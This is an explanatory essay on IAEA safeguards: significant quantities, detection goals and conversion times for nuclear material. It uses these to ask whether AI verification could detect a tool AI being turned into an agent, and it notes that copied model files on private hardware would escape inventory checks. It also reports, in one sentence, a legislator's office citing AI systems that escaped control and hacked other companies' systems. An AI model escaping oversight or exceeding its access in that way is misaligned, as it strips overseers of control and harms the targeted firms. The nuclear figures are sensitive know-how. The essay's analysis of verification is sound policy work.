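# IAEA timely-detection goals and conversion times, and whether AI verification could give comparable warning

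## What safeguards are meant to detect, and why the question arises for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the civil use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, compare the results with the state's own records, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They have to be quick as well as accurate, because a well-prepared state could turn some kinds of material into the metal parts of a bomb within days. The IAEA therefore plans inspections around estimates of how much material a bomb would take and how long a state would need to make the parts, and around goals for how soon inspectors should notice a loss.

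A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. Some proposals would let people use AI systems that answer questions but forbid powerful systems that act on their own. Whether such a rule could work depends on how long it takes to turn a permitted system into a forbidden one, and on whether anyone would notice in time.

### The treaty and its paragraph 28

Most safeguards follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China). They must not help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. In exchange, it keeps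 its right to civil nuclear technology and can expect help in acquiring it. By August 2020, 176 non-nuclear-weapon states had concluded safeguards agreements under the treaty, according to *IAEA Safeguards* by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues.

Those agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 28, safeguards are meant to provide "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from civil programmes, whether for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early discovery. Diversion means removing declared material from peaceful use.

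The words "purposes unknown" mean that inspectors don't have to find a motive. As Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, missing material can support a finding of non-compliance even if nobody knows what the state wanted it for.

Deterrence is the less obvious half of the objective. The IAEA (1983) wrote in *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* that it hoped a state that had decided on nuclear weapons would find secret diversion so risky that it would rather take another route, such as leaving the NPT. Withdrawal requires three months' notice and alerts every other government. Safeguards can thus succeed without catching anyone, if they push a would-be violator to act openly. In ordinary years, they give a state's neighbours evidence that no nuclear material has gone missing.

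### Four numbers that paragraph 28 leaves out

Paragraph 28 is too general to plan an inspection from. It gives no figures for a significant quantity or timely detection, and it doesn't specify how probable detection must be for a government to see it as a risk. Because no measurement is exact, planners must also decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm, meaning a wrong conclusion that a state has broken its agreement. The IAEA put early-1980s measurement uncertainty at about one per cent of the material in plants that handle powders and liquids. In a large enough plant, measurement error could therefore exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

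The amount of work inspectors have to do depends largely on the chosen detection probability. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the state has swapped five of them for dummies. An inspector who checks 37 containers at random, with an instrument that always recognises a dummy, has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. An inspector who checks five has a 23 per cent chance. Both could truthfully report taking a random sample, but only the first inspector would worry a government that was thinking of cheating.

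The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of experts who are invited by the IAEA's Director General and serve in a personal capacity, spent several years estimating the numbers and submitted its estimates in 1977. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) recounts that SAGSI offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging their performance, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also recorded in its account of that year that the IAEA had adopted provisional values as targets.

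These numbers are therefore not legally binding. A state is not in breach if an inspection comes later than the guideline calls for, and the IAEA can set a looser goal for a particular plant where measurement or plant operations make the standard one unattainable. The IAEA also acknowledged that the numbers could not be derived from physical or technical axioms and that policy had to enter the choice.

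The clearest policy choice was to aim to detect a diversion before a state could make even one weapon from it. The planners therefore defined the significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, which is eight kilograms for plutonium. They could then base the time limits on estimates of how long the processing takes.

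Detection probability had no such basis. The IAEA's stated aim in 1983 was a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection and less than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The second figure served only to fix sample sizes, since inspectors follow up an anomaly before anyone draws a conclusion from it. Later practice, as Rosenthal and colleagues describe it, ranges from 90 per cent for some materials down to 20 per cent for others. The IAEA controls only the detection probability and cannot measure how much risk is enough to deter a government. That depends on the government's confidence in its own concealment, the penalties it expects and its domestic politics.

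### Kinds of material and ways of diverting it

The time limits differ because some materials need much less processing than others before they can be used in a weapon. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines direct-use material as nuclear material that a state could use in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further or transmuting it (changing it into another element or isotope in a reactor). This includes almost all plutonium, uranium-233, and high-enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium and the low-enriched uranium that fuels most nuclear power stations are indirect-use material, because they must be enriched or transmuted first.

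The IAEA also separates irradiated from unirradiated direct-use material. Spent reactor fuel counts as direct-use material because it contains plutonium, but the plutonium is mixed with highly radioactive fission products, so a state would need more time and effort to extract it. Its detection targets are longer when more work remains to make the material usable in a weapon: one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material, and a year for indirect-use material.

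A state might divert an SQ all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts over the period between two full stocktakings, typically about a year (protracted diversion). Inspectors can detect an abrupt diversion by checking the inventory on an interim visit. Analysts can detect a protracted diversion, if at all, only when they compare inputs, outputs and stock for the whole period and find a discrepancy too large to be measurement error.

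Short detection times are meant chiefly to catch abrupt diversion, which the IAEA considered less likely than gradual diversion in 1983. A state that took several bombs' worth of material at once would know that the next inventory would expose it, and it could obtain the same material lawfully by giving notice and leaving the treaty. The agency still planned for abrupt diversion because it expected more and more countries to acquire the technical means. This is a sensible way to plan for a rare event with grave consequences, but it requires inspectors to visit often to check for something they do not expect to find.

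Both kinds of diversion concern material that the state has declared. For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA now also aims to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The last of these aims came late in practice. INFCIRC/153 had always covered "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, but some governments, including West Germany's and Japan's, read the obligation more narrowly, and inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in 1991 finally settled the argument.

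### From the inspector to the Security Council

Inspectors report any non-compliance they find to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board then calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the case to all members, the United Nations General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council in 2004, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011.

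Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA template, the Board can go to the Security Council without proof of diversion. It only has to find that inspectors are unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, for instance because the state has shut them out. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand urgent action from a state even while a formal dispute is under way. Without these two provisions, a violator could gain months by refusing access and then arguing about the refusal.

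The IAEA's Board can suspend assistance, ask for the return of supplied material and suspend a state's privileges as a member, but the agency has no means of physically stopping anyone, so enforcement is left to others. Rosenthal and colleagues describe its function as sounding the alarm. The warning window is the time between detection of a violation and completion of the forbidden thing. The reports, the Board meeting, the diplomacy and any pressure from other governments all have to fit into that window.

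### Proposals to permit tools and forbid agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closest to proposing a tool-only regime for AI, in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and to encourage powerful, trustworthy AI tools instead. He cites limits on nuclear technology as one precedent. Because he targets the combination of all three properties, a weak or narrow agent might well remain legal. A ban on all agents would be simpler to state and much harsher.

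Two legislative proposals are related to a tool-only rule, but both draw the line at superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on an artificial mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His House ally Greg Casar spoke of banning systems "too powerful to control". Sanders's office cited recent cases, acknowledged by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In Britain the MP Alex Sobel, who contrasted superintelligence with a tool that people can use, presented a bill that would make developing superintelligent AI a crime. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the bill would also monitor and curtail precursors to superintelligence. This makes it the closer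 of the two proposals to safeguards, which also start well before a weapon is finished.

All such rules need a boundary, but Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* places AI systems on a continuous spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents. Many systems mainly provide information and leave the action to the user, while others take actions themselves, with more or less oversight. A verifier would have to choose a point on that spectrum and watch for systems that cross it.

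Tool AI and agents are at opposite ends of a spectrum. Tool AI answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals through its own sequence of actions. For example, a translation program turns a letter into English, and a person decides what to do about it. An agent plans and takes many actions towards a goal, with little human direction. If asked to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, it searches for flights, compares hotels, pays, and starts again if the flight it wanted sells out. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), the difference is who makes the decisions: in an agent, the model itself chooses which outside programs to use, with what inputs and in what order. In *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), an agent also observes the result of each action and uses it to guide the next.

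Engineers, confusingly, use the word "tool" for the outside programs. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studies 177,000 tools in this sense. It singles out general-purpose programs for action, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code, because they most expand what an agent can do. Tool AI, by contrast, is a whole system that lacks an agent's freedom to act.

Tool-to-agent conversion is any change of software or training that makes a tool AI work as an agent. The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop and lets it use programs, files or websites. Even a short script counts as a scaffold if it asks a chatbot what to do with the next email in an inbox, carries out the answer, shows the chatbot the result and asks again.

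Other methods alter the model. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A shop might train a general chatbot on its old letters to customers, for instance, so that it picks up the house style. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to act. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* cites an early example, Toolformer, a language model that learned to call outside programs from a few demonstrations and kept all of its general language ability. Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward. A chess program, for example, plays thousands of games against itself and becomes more likely to play the kinds of moves that led to wins.

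The IAEA sorts uranium and plutonium by how much work remains before they could be used in a weapon, and one could sort AI models by how much work remains before they could do harm. A model that needs only a scaffold would correspond loosely to unirradiated direct-use material, and one that first needs long training to indirect-use material. The comparison is weaker for detection. In explaining why safeguards developed around nuclear material, the IAEA noted that it is easy to detect and measure accurately, and that in the early years it was scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. A trained model is a computer file, so copying it leaves the original in place and an inventory check would find nothing missing.

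The copy can also run on private hardware, where no verifier is looking. Private hardware means any computer outside a declared data centre, which is a computing site registered with a verifier and open to its checks. Examples range from a gaming computer in a bedroom to a small firm's rack of unregistered servers. The nuclear counterpart is an undeclared plant, for which inspectors have no accounting records to check.

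## Significant quantities: how much material counts

The IAEA sets a separate SQ for each kind of nuclear material. Its 2022 glossary lists these values:

| Material | Type | One SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
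| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 t of thorium |

The plutonium value applies to any mixture of isotopes except plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, which engineers use as a heat source in small, long-lasting generators.

Inspectors aim to check each site enough between full stocktakings to conclude that nobody has diverted an SQ or more. The SQ is a unit for planning that work, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating it as the exact amount of material a bomb needs.

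### What an SQ includes

An SQ allows for the material that a state would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacturing, so the finished weapon would contain less than an SQ. It also differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Critical mass depends on the material's purity, shape and surroundings, whereas the IAEA needed one round number for each category.

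The IAEA claims only that it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb being made from one SQ of material. An SQ is not the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to that description and to the looser one of an SQ as roughly a bomb's worth.

NRC staff worried about another misreading, that losing less than an SQ would be acceptable. Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, passed the staff's comments to the commissioners, including a warning that repeated small diversions should concern inspectors too. The IAEA may treat even the removal of less than an SQ as an abrupt diversion if the amount is a large share of the declared stock.

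People often misjudge amounts of uranium by counting the total mass of the material. The SQ refers only to the uranium-235 in it, which can make up anywhere from 20 to more than 90 per cent of high-enriched uranium. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) collects some mistakes made by officials. In one, an Israeli intelligence chief said that Iran's 100 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. It contained 20 kilograms of uranium-235, which is less than one SQ.

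The White House described 400 kilograms of high-enriched uranium, removed from other countries, as enough for 16 bombs. Dividing 400 by 25 gives 16, but an SQ is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and some of the material was only 30 or 40 per cent uranium-235. At an average of 36 per cent, it would have contained 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or just under six SQs. AP's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which by the same arithmetic would be at most about ten and a half SQs.

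### Where the values came from

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is eight kilograms. According to the physicist Thomas Cochran, government spokespeople had long said a simple first bomb would contain five to six kilograms, and the IAEA added an allowance for manufacturing losses. Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that campaigned for lower values.

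Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, report that the IAEA cited a 1967 United Nations study as its source for the three direct-use values. The General Assembly had requested the study to examine the effects of nuclear weapons and what acquiring them would mean for a country's economy and security. Twelve experts, from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Japan and Sweden, agreed on the text unanimously. Much of the first part of the published version, *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (United Nations, 1968), describes what such weapons would do to cities, and an annex covers the basic costs of warheads. The experts finished the study before the NPT opened for signature. They were informing a debate about whether countries should want nuclear weapons, and nobody had asked them to set an inspection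 threshold.

The uranium values are harder to trace, but a declassified American file gives some idea of how officials arrived at such numbers. In October 1977 the State Department cabled its missions abroad a proposal for how much missing material safeguards should be able to detect in a state over a year: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 kilograms of uranium-233, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in more highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in other uranium, and 20 tonnes of thorium. The IAEA uses the same amounts today.

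Shea and Smith, who ran two of the NRC's offices, told the commissioners that the figures came mainly from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Nobody had done a formal study to derive them or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another. The drafters added that 100 kilograms would also be acceptable for the 75-kilogram value. They capped the total weight of uranium at 20 tonnes because states could already exempt that much depleted uranium from safeguards.

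It isn't clear how much the cable influenced the IAEA. Its drafters wanted to send it before a September meeting of SAGSI, the IAEA's advisory group, but missed the date. Still, officials from the same agencies had spent the year preparing advice for SAGSI's American member, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the influence could have run in either direction.

The NRC staff also doubted that the goals were achievable. They thought inspectors might be unable to meet the plutonium goal in any country with a reprocessing plant (one that extracts plutonium from spent fuel) handling 100 tonnes or more a year. The State Department thought the goals should not be loosened to fit current abilities, since the shortfall would show where the IAEA needed more money and research. The NRC staff agreed that a goal should be something to work toward, but they wanted a conceivable way to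 reach it within a reasonable time. They feared that impractical numbers would turn people against setting goals at all.

### The jump at 20 per cent

The amount of uranium that makes up one SQ is the SQ divided by the fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235. At 20 per cent, for example, it is 25 kilograms divided by 0.2, or 125 kilograms.

| Enrichment | SQ in uranium-235 | Total uranium in one SQ |
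|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 kg | 28 kg |
| 20% | 25 kg | 125 kg |
| 19.9% | 75 kg | 377 kg |
| 10% | 75 kg | 750 kg |
| 4.5% (typical of power-station fuel) | 75 kg | 1,670 kg |

Uranium enriched to 20 per cent is practically the same material as uranium enriched to 19.9 per cent. Yet 375 kilograms counts as three SQs at 20 per cent and slightly less than one at 19.9 per cent. If the material is unirradiated, the target for detecting an abrupt diversion also goes from one month to a year at the lower enrichment.

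The IAEA also has a measure without this jump, the effective kilogram, which Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues recommend for comparing uranium of different enrichments. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. By this measure, 375 kilograms comes to 15 effective kilograms at 20 per cent and 14.9 at 19.9 per cent. The jump in SQs comes from the classification, since the uranium is nearly the same in both cases.

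Low enrichments can be treated more leniently because the smaller the share of uranium-235, the more uranium a bomb would need, until the device became too unwieldy to be practical. That change is gradual, but a rule needs a boundary somewhere.

Uranium below 20 per cent needs further enrichment, which can explain its longer time limit but not why its SQ should be three times as large. Cochran calculated that one SQ of uranium at about 20 per cent, counted as indirect-use material, would yield about three SQs of weapons-grade uranium after further enrichment. A state could therefore divert slightly less than the amount the IAEA plans to detect and still have enough to produce nearly three SQs of weapons-grade uranium.

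In 1978 the NRC staff had made the opposite complaint, that 75 kilograms of low-enriched uranium was disproportionately small beside 25 kilograms of high-enriched uranium, because low-enriched uranium could not be used directly in a bomb in any quantity. They concluded that either the high-enriched value was too high or the low-enriched value was too low. The low-enriched value should be larger if the test is what a state could use immediately, and smaller if the test is what the material could become. The cable treats 100 kilograms as just as acceptable as 75, and does not seem to settle which test applies.

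The cable's drafters had also wanted the line at 10 per cent enrichment, though they were prepared to accept 20, and they opposed an intermediate category. The NRC staff argued for 20 per cent because American domestic rules already used it and the cable gave no reason for 10. A line at 10 per cent would only have moved the jump in the size of one SQ, which would have gone from 250 kilograms of uranium at 10 per cent enrichment to about 760 at 9.9.

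For most power stations the choice made no difference, because they run on fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent. It matters much more for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235. HALEU is the preferred fuel for many proposed small reactors, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

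Companies are now arranging to supply HALEU commercially. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reports on plans for a commercial-scale plant at Pelindaba. World Nuclear News' *Urenco, Blykalla sign HALEU deal* (2026) reports that a month later Urenco agreed to supply enrichment for a reactor that the Swedish developer Blykalla plans to build in the United States.

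In June 2024 five researchers, including the physicists Edwin Lyman and Richard Garwin, argued in *Science* that a state or group could use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) directly in nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) presents this as a challenge to a widely held assumption. Seed Daily reported that the researchers suggested limiting the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 per cent, which they thought would let many reactor designs go ahead at modest cost. If the industry exceeded that limit, they wanted HALEU to have the same protection against theft as plutonium and high-enriched uranium.

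The American Nuclear Society, which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, replied in an open letter to *Science* (2024). It accepted that the discussion was important but was "unconvinced" that HALEU could cause a surge in proliferation, according to Salem (2024), in *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story*. It also objected to the idea of the United States imposing limits on its own. Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, answered in January 2025 that she was finalising plans for a National Academies study of the risks. She wrote that the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel all mattered, which would mean that no single enrichment percentage can separate safe fuel from dangerous fuel.

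Under both American and international rules for guarding material against theft, HALEU never reaches the most protected category, however much of it is in one place (Lyman 2025, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*). Lyman notes that American national laboratories have called its direct use in weapons impractical but not impossible. From public information and computer codes, he concludes that HALEU containing about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 deserves protection similar to the top category. That is roughly 100 kilograms of fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, or about a quarter of one IAEA SQ.

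In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2025, Lyman used the declassified cable to question the 20 per cent line and called for an international review of reactors that need HALEU. The cable is good evidence that officials chose the line and could have chosen another, but it only weakly supports a 10 per cent line, because its drafters gave no technical case for that figure either.

### Whether the direct-use values are too high

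In 1994 the NRDC asked the IAEA to cut its direct-use values to about an eighth, which would make one SQ one kilogram of plutonium or uranium-233, or three kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran and Paine argued that the existing values rested on an outdated idea of what a country without nuclear weapons could do. The IAEA had acknowledged that advanced techniques could reduce the amount needed, but had disregarded them as special cases open only to nuclear-weapon states. Cochran and Paine replied that much of the relevant knowledge had since become public, and that safeguards also cover highly industrialised countries such as Japan and Germany.

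They also raised two objections that do not depend on bomb design. A state could take material from several sites, so the amount inspectors look for at each one should be well below what a weapon requires. The allowance for manufacturing losses also raises the threshold, even though a state could recover some of the lost material.

They imagined a fuel plant where 15 kilograms of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operators can measure this residue only to within 10 per cent. After five years the residue is 75 kilograms and the uncertainty is 7.5 kilograms, close to the current SQ of eight kilograms. With an SQ of one kilogram, the uncertainty would be too large within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out. The five-year figure assumes that all the measurement errors are in the same direction. If they partly cancelled out, the uncertainty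 would take longer to reach eight kilograms but would still exceed one kilogram in the first year.

The US government also uses lower numbers. Moore reports that the Department of Energy sets its SQ for plutonium at four kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The NRC requires its strictest protection for any holding that reaches five kilograms under a formula that counts plutonium and uranium-233 two and a half times as much as uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium, so two kilograms of plutonium are enough. The NRC's rule is meant to stop thieves, who might strike more than once, so its threshold isn't necessarily right for the IAEA, which is trying to detect diversion by a state.

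Other experts disagreed about whether to lower the standard and by how much. Garwin thought the right value for plutonium was between the old one and the NRDC's, and at most four kilograms. William Quirk, a weapons expert at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, favoured a reduction if it was economically feasible. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design work at Los Alamos, strongly opposed it. He accepted that sophisticated designers could manage with less material but doubted that terrorists could, and he called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

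A lower value might not suit every material. Moore cites a 2016 article in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the SQs of various materials and the categories that national regulators use. They found that the current values could leave some materials under-regulated and others subject to disproportionately tight accounting. A revision based on these findings would raise some values and lower others, and might save money.

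### Why the values have stayed the same

The IAEA conceded much of the technical argument in 1994, when its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, because they set the benchmarks. He added that the agency's annual spending on inspections, $68 million, could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses.

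The agency's head of safeguards was more guarded in his formal reply. He wrote that the IAEA had reviewed the values repeatedly. Each time, after weighing the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, it had found insufficient reason to change them. He also pointed out that there is always some probability of detecting a diversion smaller than one SQ.

Sampling illustrates his point. In the earlier example of 100 containers, an inspector who checked 37 had a 91 per cent chance of catching a state that had swapped five. Suppose those five held one SQ in total. The chance falls to 61 per cent if the state swaps only two, and to 37 per cent if it swaps one. If a bomb needs only two containers' worth, the inspector has a 61 per cent chance of catching a state that takes just enough for one, well below the chance the IAEA planned for.

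The IAEA defines an SQ as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. Defenders of the current values can fairly say that an SQ is only a planning unit, but by this definition, if four kilograms of plutonium could make a bomb, the SQ should be no higher than that. Moore, who defends the concept against careless use, accepts that the current values would then leave an arguable "hole" in the system. He wants the IAEA to keep evaluating the risk and to adjust the values if it grows too large.

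Changing the significant quantities (SQs) would take political agreement as well as money. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ would require inspections about twice as often, and he considers the IAEA chronically underfunded. Industry has resisted too. In 1994 an executive at an American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels said that the NRDC's proposal would force companies to refit all their facilities, and that its hidden purpose was to shut down reprocessing. Her suspicion had some basis, because Cochran did object to the commercial use of weapons-usable material, but his motives didn't affect whether his numbers were right.

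A lower SQ could also affect the IAEA's time limits. Cochran noted in 2005 that a substantial cut might significantly change the estimated conversion times, which assume that a state has to process a full SQ.

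## Conversion times: how long each form of material takes

The IAEA's conversion time is an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal components of a weapon. Paragraph 28 calls for timely detection, which the safeguards specialists Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) take to mean detection before the state completes the process that ends in a weapon. The IAEA published these estimates in 2022, shown here beside the stages that remain in each case:

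| Material at the start | Stages that remain | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | Make the parts | Days (7–10) |
| The same materials, unirradiated, as pure compounds, mixed oxide or scrap | Produce metal; make the parts | Weeks (1–3) |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Separate them from the fuel; produce metal; make the parts | Months (1–3) |
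| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment; thorium | Enrich the uranium, or irradiate the material in a reactor and separate the product; produce metal; make the parts | Months (3–12) |

Mixed oxide is a reactor fuel that combines plutonium and uranium. According to the IAEA, no single factor determines the range of one to three weeks, but pure compounds tend towards the lower end and mixtures and scrap towards the upper.

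Conversion takes longer when more industrial stages remain. Spent fuel is also harder to process because people have to handle it remotely and behind shielding. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) ranks materials by chemical difficulty in much the same order, from pure metals to spent fuel, in *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*.

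### What the estimates assume

The times are short because the IAEA assumes that all the plants the state needs for conversion and manufacturing already exist. It also assumes that the state's engineers have tested their methods, for instance by making dummy parts from a substitute material, and have made, assembled and tested all the weapon's non-nuclear parts. The times exclude moving the material to the plant, assembling the weapon and anything that happens afterwards.

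For most countries, the assumption about plants is very cautious. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted 18 civilian enrichment plants and five commercial reprocessing plants operating worldwide in 2012. A state without a reprocessing plant would have to build one before it could use its spent fuel. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that estimated that building a small, crude plant would take four to six months, and a Sandia study that estimated about eight months for the preparations. Both estimates exceed the one to three months the IAEA allows for the whole conversion.

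However, a state can build the plant first and divert the fuel afterwards. Cochran notes that Israel hid a reprocessing plant beneath its Dimona reactor for years. Conversion time runs from the diversion, so work finished beforehand doesn't add to it. (Similarly, a software developer can write a scaffold before obtaining the model it will run.) So the assumption overstates the danger from a state that has not prepared and is about right for one that has, and an inspector who only counts declared material can't tell the two apart. The IAEA therefore based its inspection rules on the premise that it can't rule out the necessary capabilities in any state, whatever else it knows about that state.

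The IAEA has relaxed this premise in one case. James Larrimore, a retired IAEA official, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the agency lengthened its detection target for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year in countries where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. It reasoned that inspectors would probably notice secret preparations for reprocessing, so the longer target depends on their ability to find hidden plants.

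The assumptions about rehearsals and non-nuclear parts are harder to test by inspection, because neither kind of work needs diverted material, so no material would be missing from the accounts. These assumptions also leave some real differences between materials out of the conversion times. DFAT estimates that developing a weapon from ordinary power-reactor plutonium would take several times as long as developing one from high-enriched uranium, partly because the non-nuclear components would have to be more sophisticated. The IAEA's conversion time is seven to ten days for both metals, because it assumes that those components are already finished.

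Leaving out transport and assembly also makes the estimates cautious, because a state would need somewhat longer than the times in the table. During the Second World War, moving uranium metal from the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos took about two days. Two extra days matter if the rest of the work takes a week, but hardly matter if it takes six months.

The estimate isn't cautious about plant size. The IAEA assumes that the plants exist but states no assumption about how large they are. Size has little effect on how long it takes to shape a few metal parts, but it largely determines how long enrichment takes.

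### How the definitions changed

The conversion times did not change between the IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries, but the placement of the readiness assumptions did. In 2001 the IAEA attached them to the detection time, and only for states without an additional protocol (a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access) and states where the agency had not concluded that undeclared nuclear material and activities were absent. For these states, detection time was to approximately match conversion time. A longer detection time could be acceptable for other states.

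By 2022 the IAEA had written the assumptions into the definition of conversion time, with no exception for states in good standing. The conversion time for plutonium metal is now seven to ten days for every country, and the agency can be lenient only later, when it plans inspections. This is tidier, since a government's record with inspectors doesn't affect how fast its engineers can work.

The meaning of detection time changed more. In 2001 it was the maximum time that might pass between a diversion and its detection, which is a limit on the inspectors. In 2022 it became an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to weapons material, which depends on the state's speed. Detecting a step too late is the same failure under either definition, but the 2022 wording no longer makes it sound like a missed deadline.

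The IAEA also dropped its 2001 statement that it assumed a violating state would choose a sequence of actions with minimal risk of discovery until it had made at least one weapon. That assumption fits a state working in secret, but not one that expels the inspectors and openly takes over its own plants, which is usually called breakout.

### Metal and unirradiated compounds

Cochran tested the table row by row in his 2005 review. For metal, he used the record of Little Boy, the uranium bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima. He estimated that Oak Ridge could not have produced enough uranium for it before 14 July 1945. The last finished components left New Mexico by air on the morning of 26 July. If the uranium took two days to travel from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos had at most about nine days to make the last components.

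The episode fits the IAEA's assumptions well. The non-nuclear parts were complete before all the uranium arrived, and Los Alamos had been receiving the metal in batches for about a year, so its staff had some experience with it. The bomb also contained more than one SQ. Cochran concluded that seven to ten days was reasonable for a state today. He inferred the nine-day figure from estimated production and shipping dates in a single case, but it shows that the IAEA's figure is physically plausible.

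Few have disputed this row since. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American think tank that commissioned Cochran's estimates, still lists them beside the IAEA's in its briefing slides (NPEC, 2025), and the two are identical for metal.

For unirradiated compounds and mixtures, Cochran accepted one week but thought three weeks "unnecessarily generous". He argued that producing the metal adds only a few days to the time needed to make the parts. But his example was pure plutonium compounds, and the IAEA associates the upper end of its range with mixtures and scrap, so the two positions are closer than they look. A cautious planner would still use one week, because a state with a choice would presumably take its purest material.

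### Spent fuel in a country that reprocesses

Cochran did not dispute the conversion time of one to three months for irradiated fuel in general. He noted that operators normally cool spent power-reactor fuel for 180 days or more before reprocessing it, so the range suits fuel that has already been stored for some time.

Cochran's objection concerned countries that already run a reprocessing plant, even a pilot plant. He argued that such a state could take plutonium the plant had already separated, so the conversion time should be one to three weeks, the same as for unirradiated compounds. The IAEA's table already puts separated plutonium in the second row, wherever it is, so Cochran was disputing the idea that a state with a reprocessing plant would start with spent fuel.

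The argument depends on whether inspectors would miss the separated plutonium. Cochran put the normal discrepancy in a reprocessing plant's accounts at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material that passes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 per cent of it plutonium, processes some 800 kilograms of plutonium. The discrepancy would be four to eight kilograms a year, or half to one SQ. A plant ten times as large would accumulate the same discrepancy in about a month.

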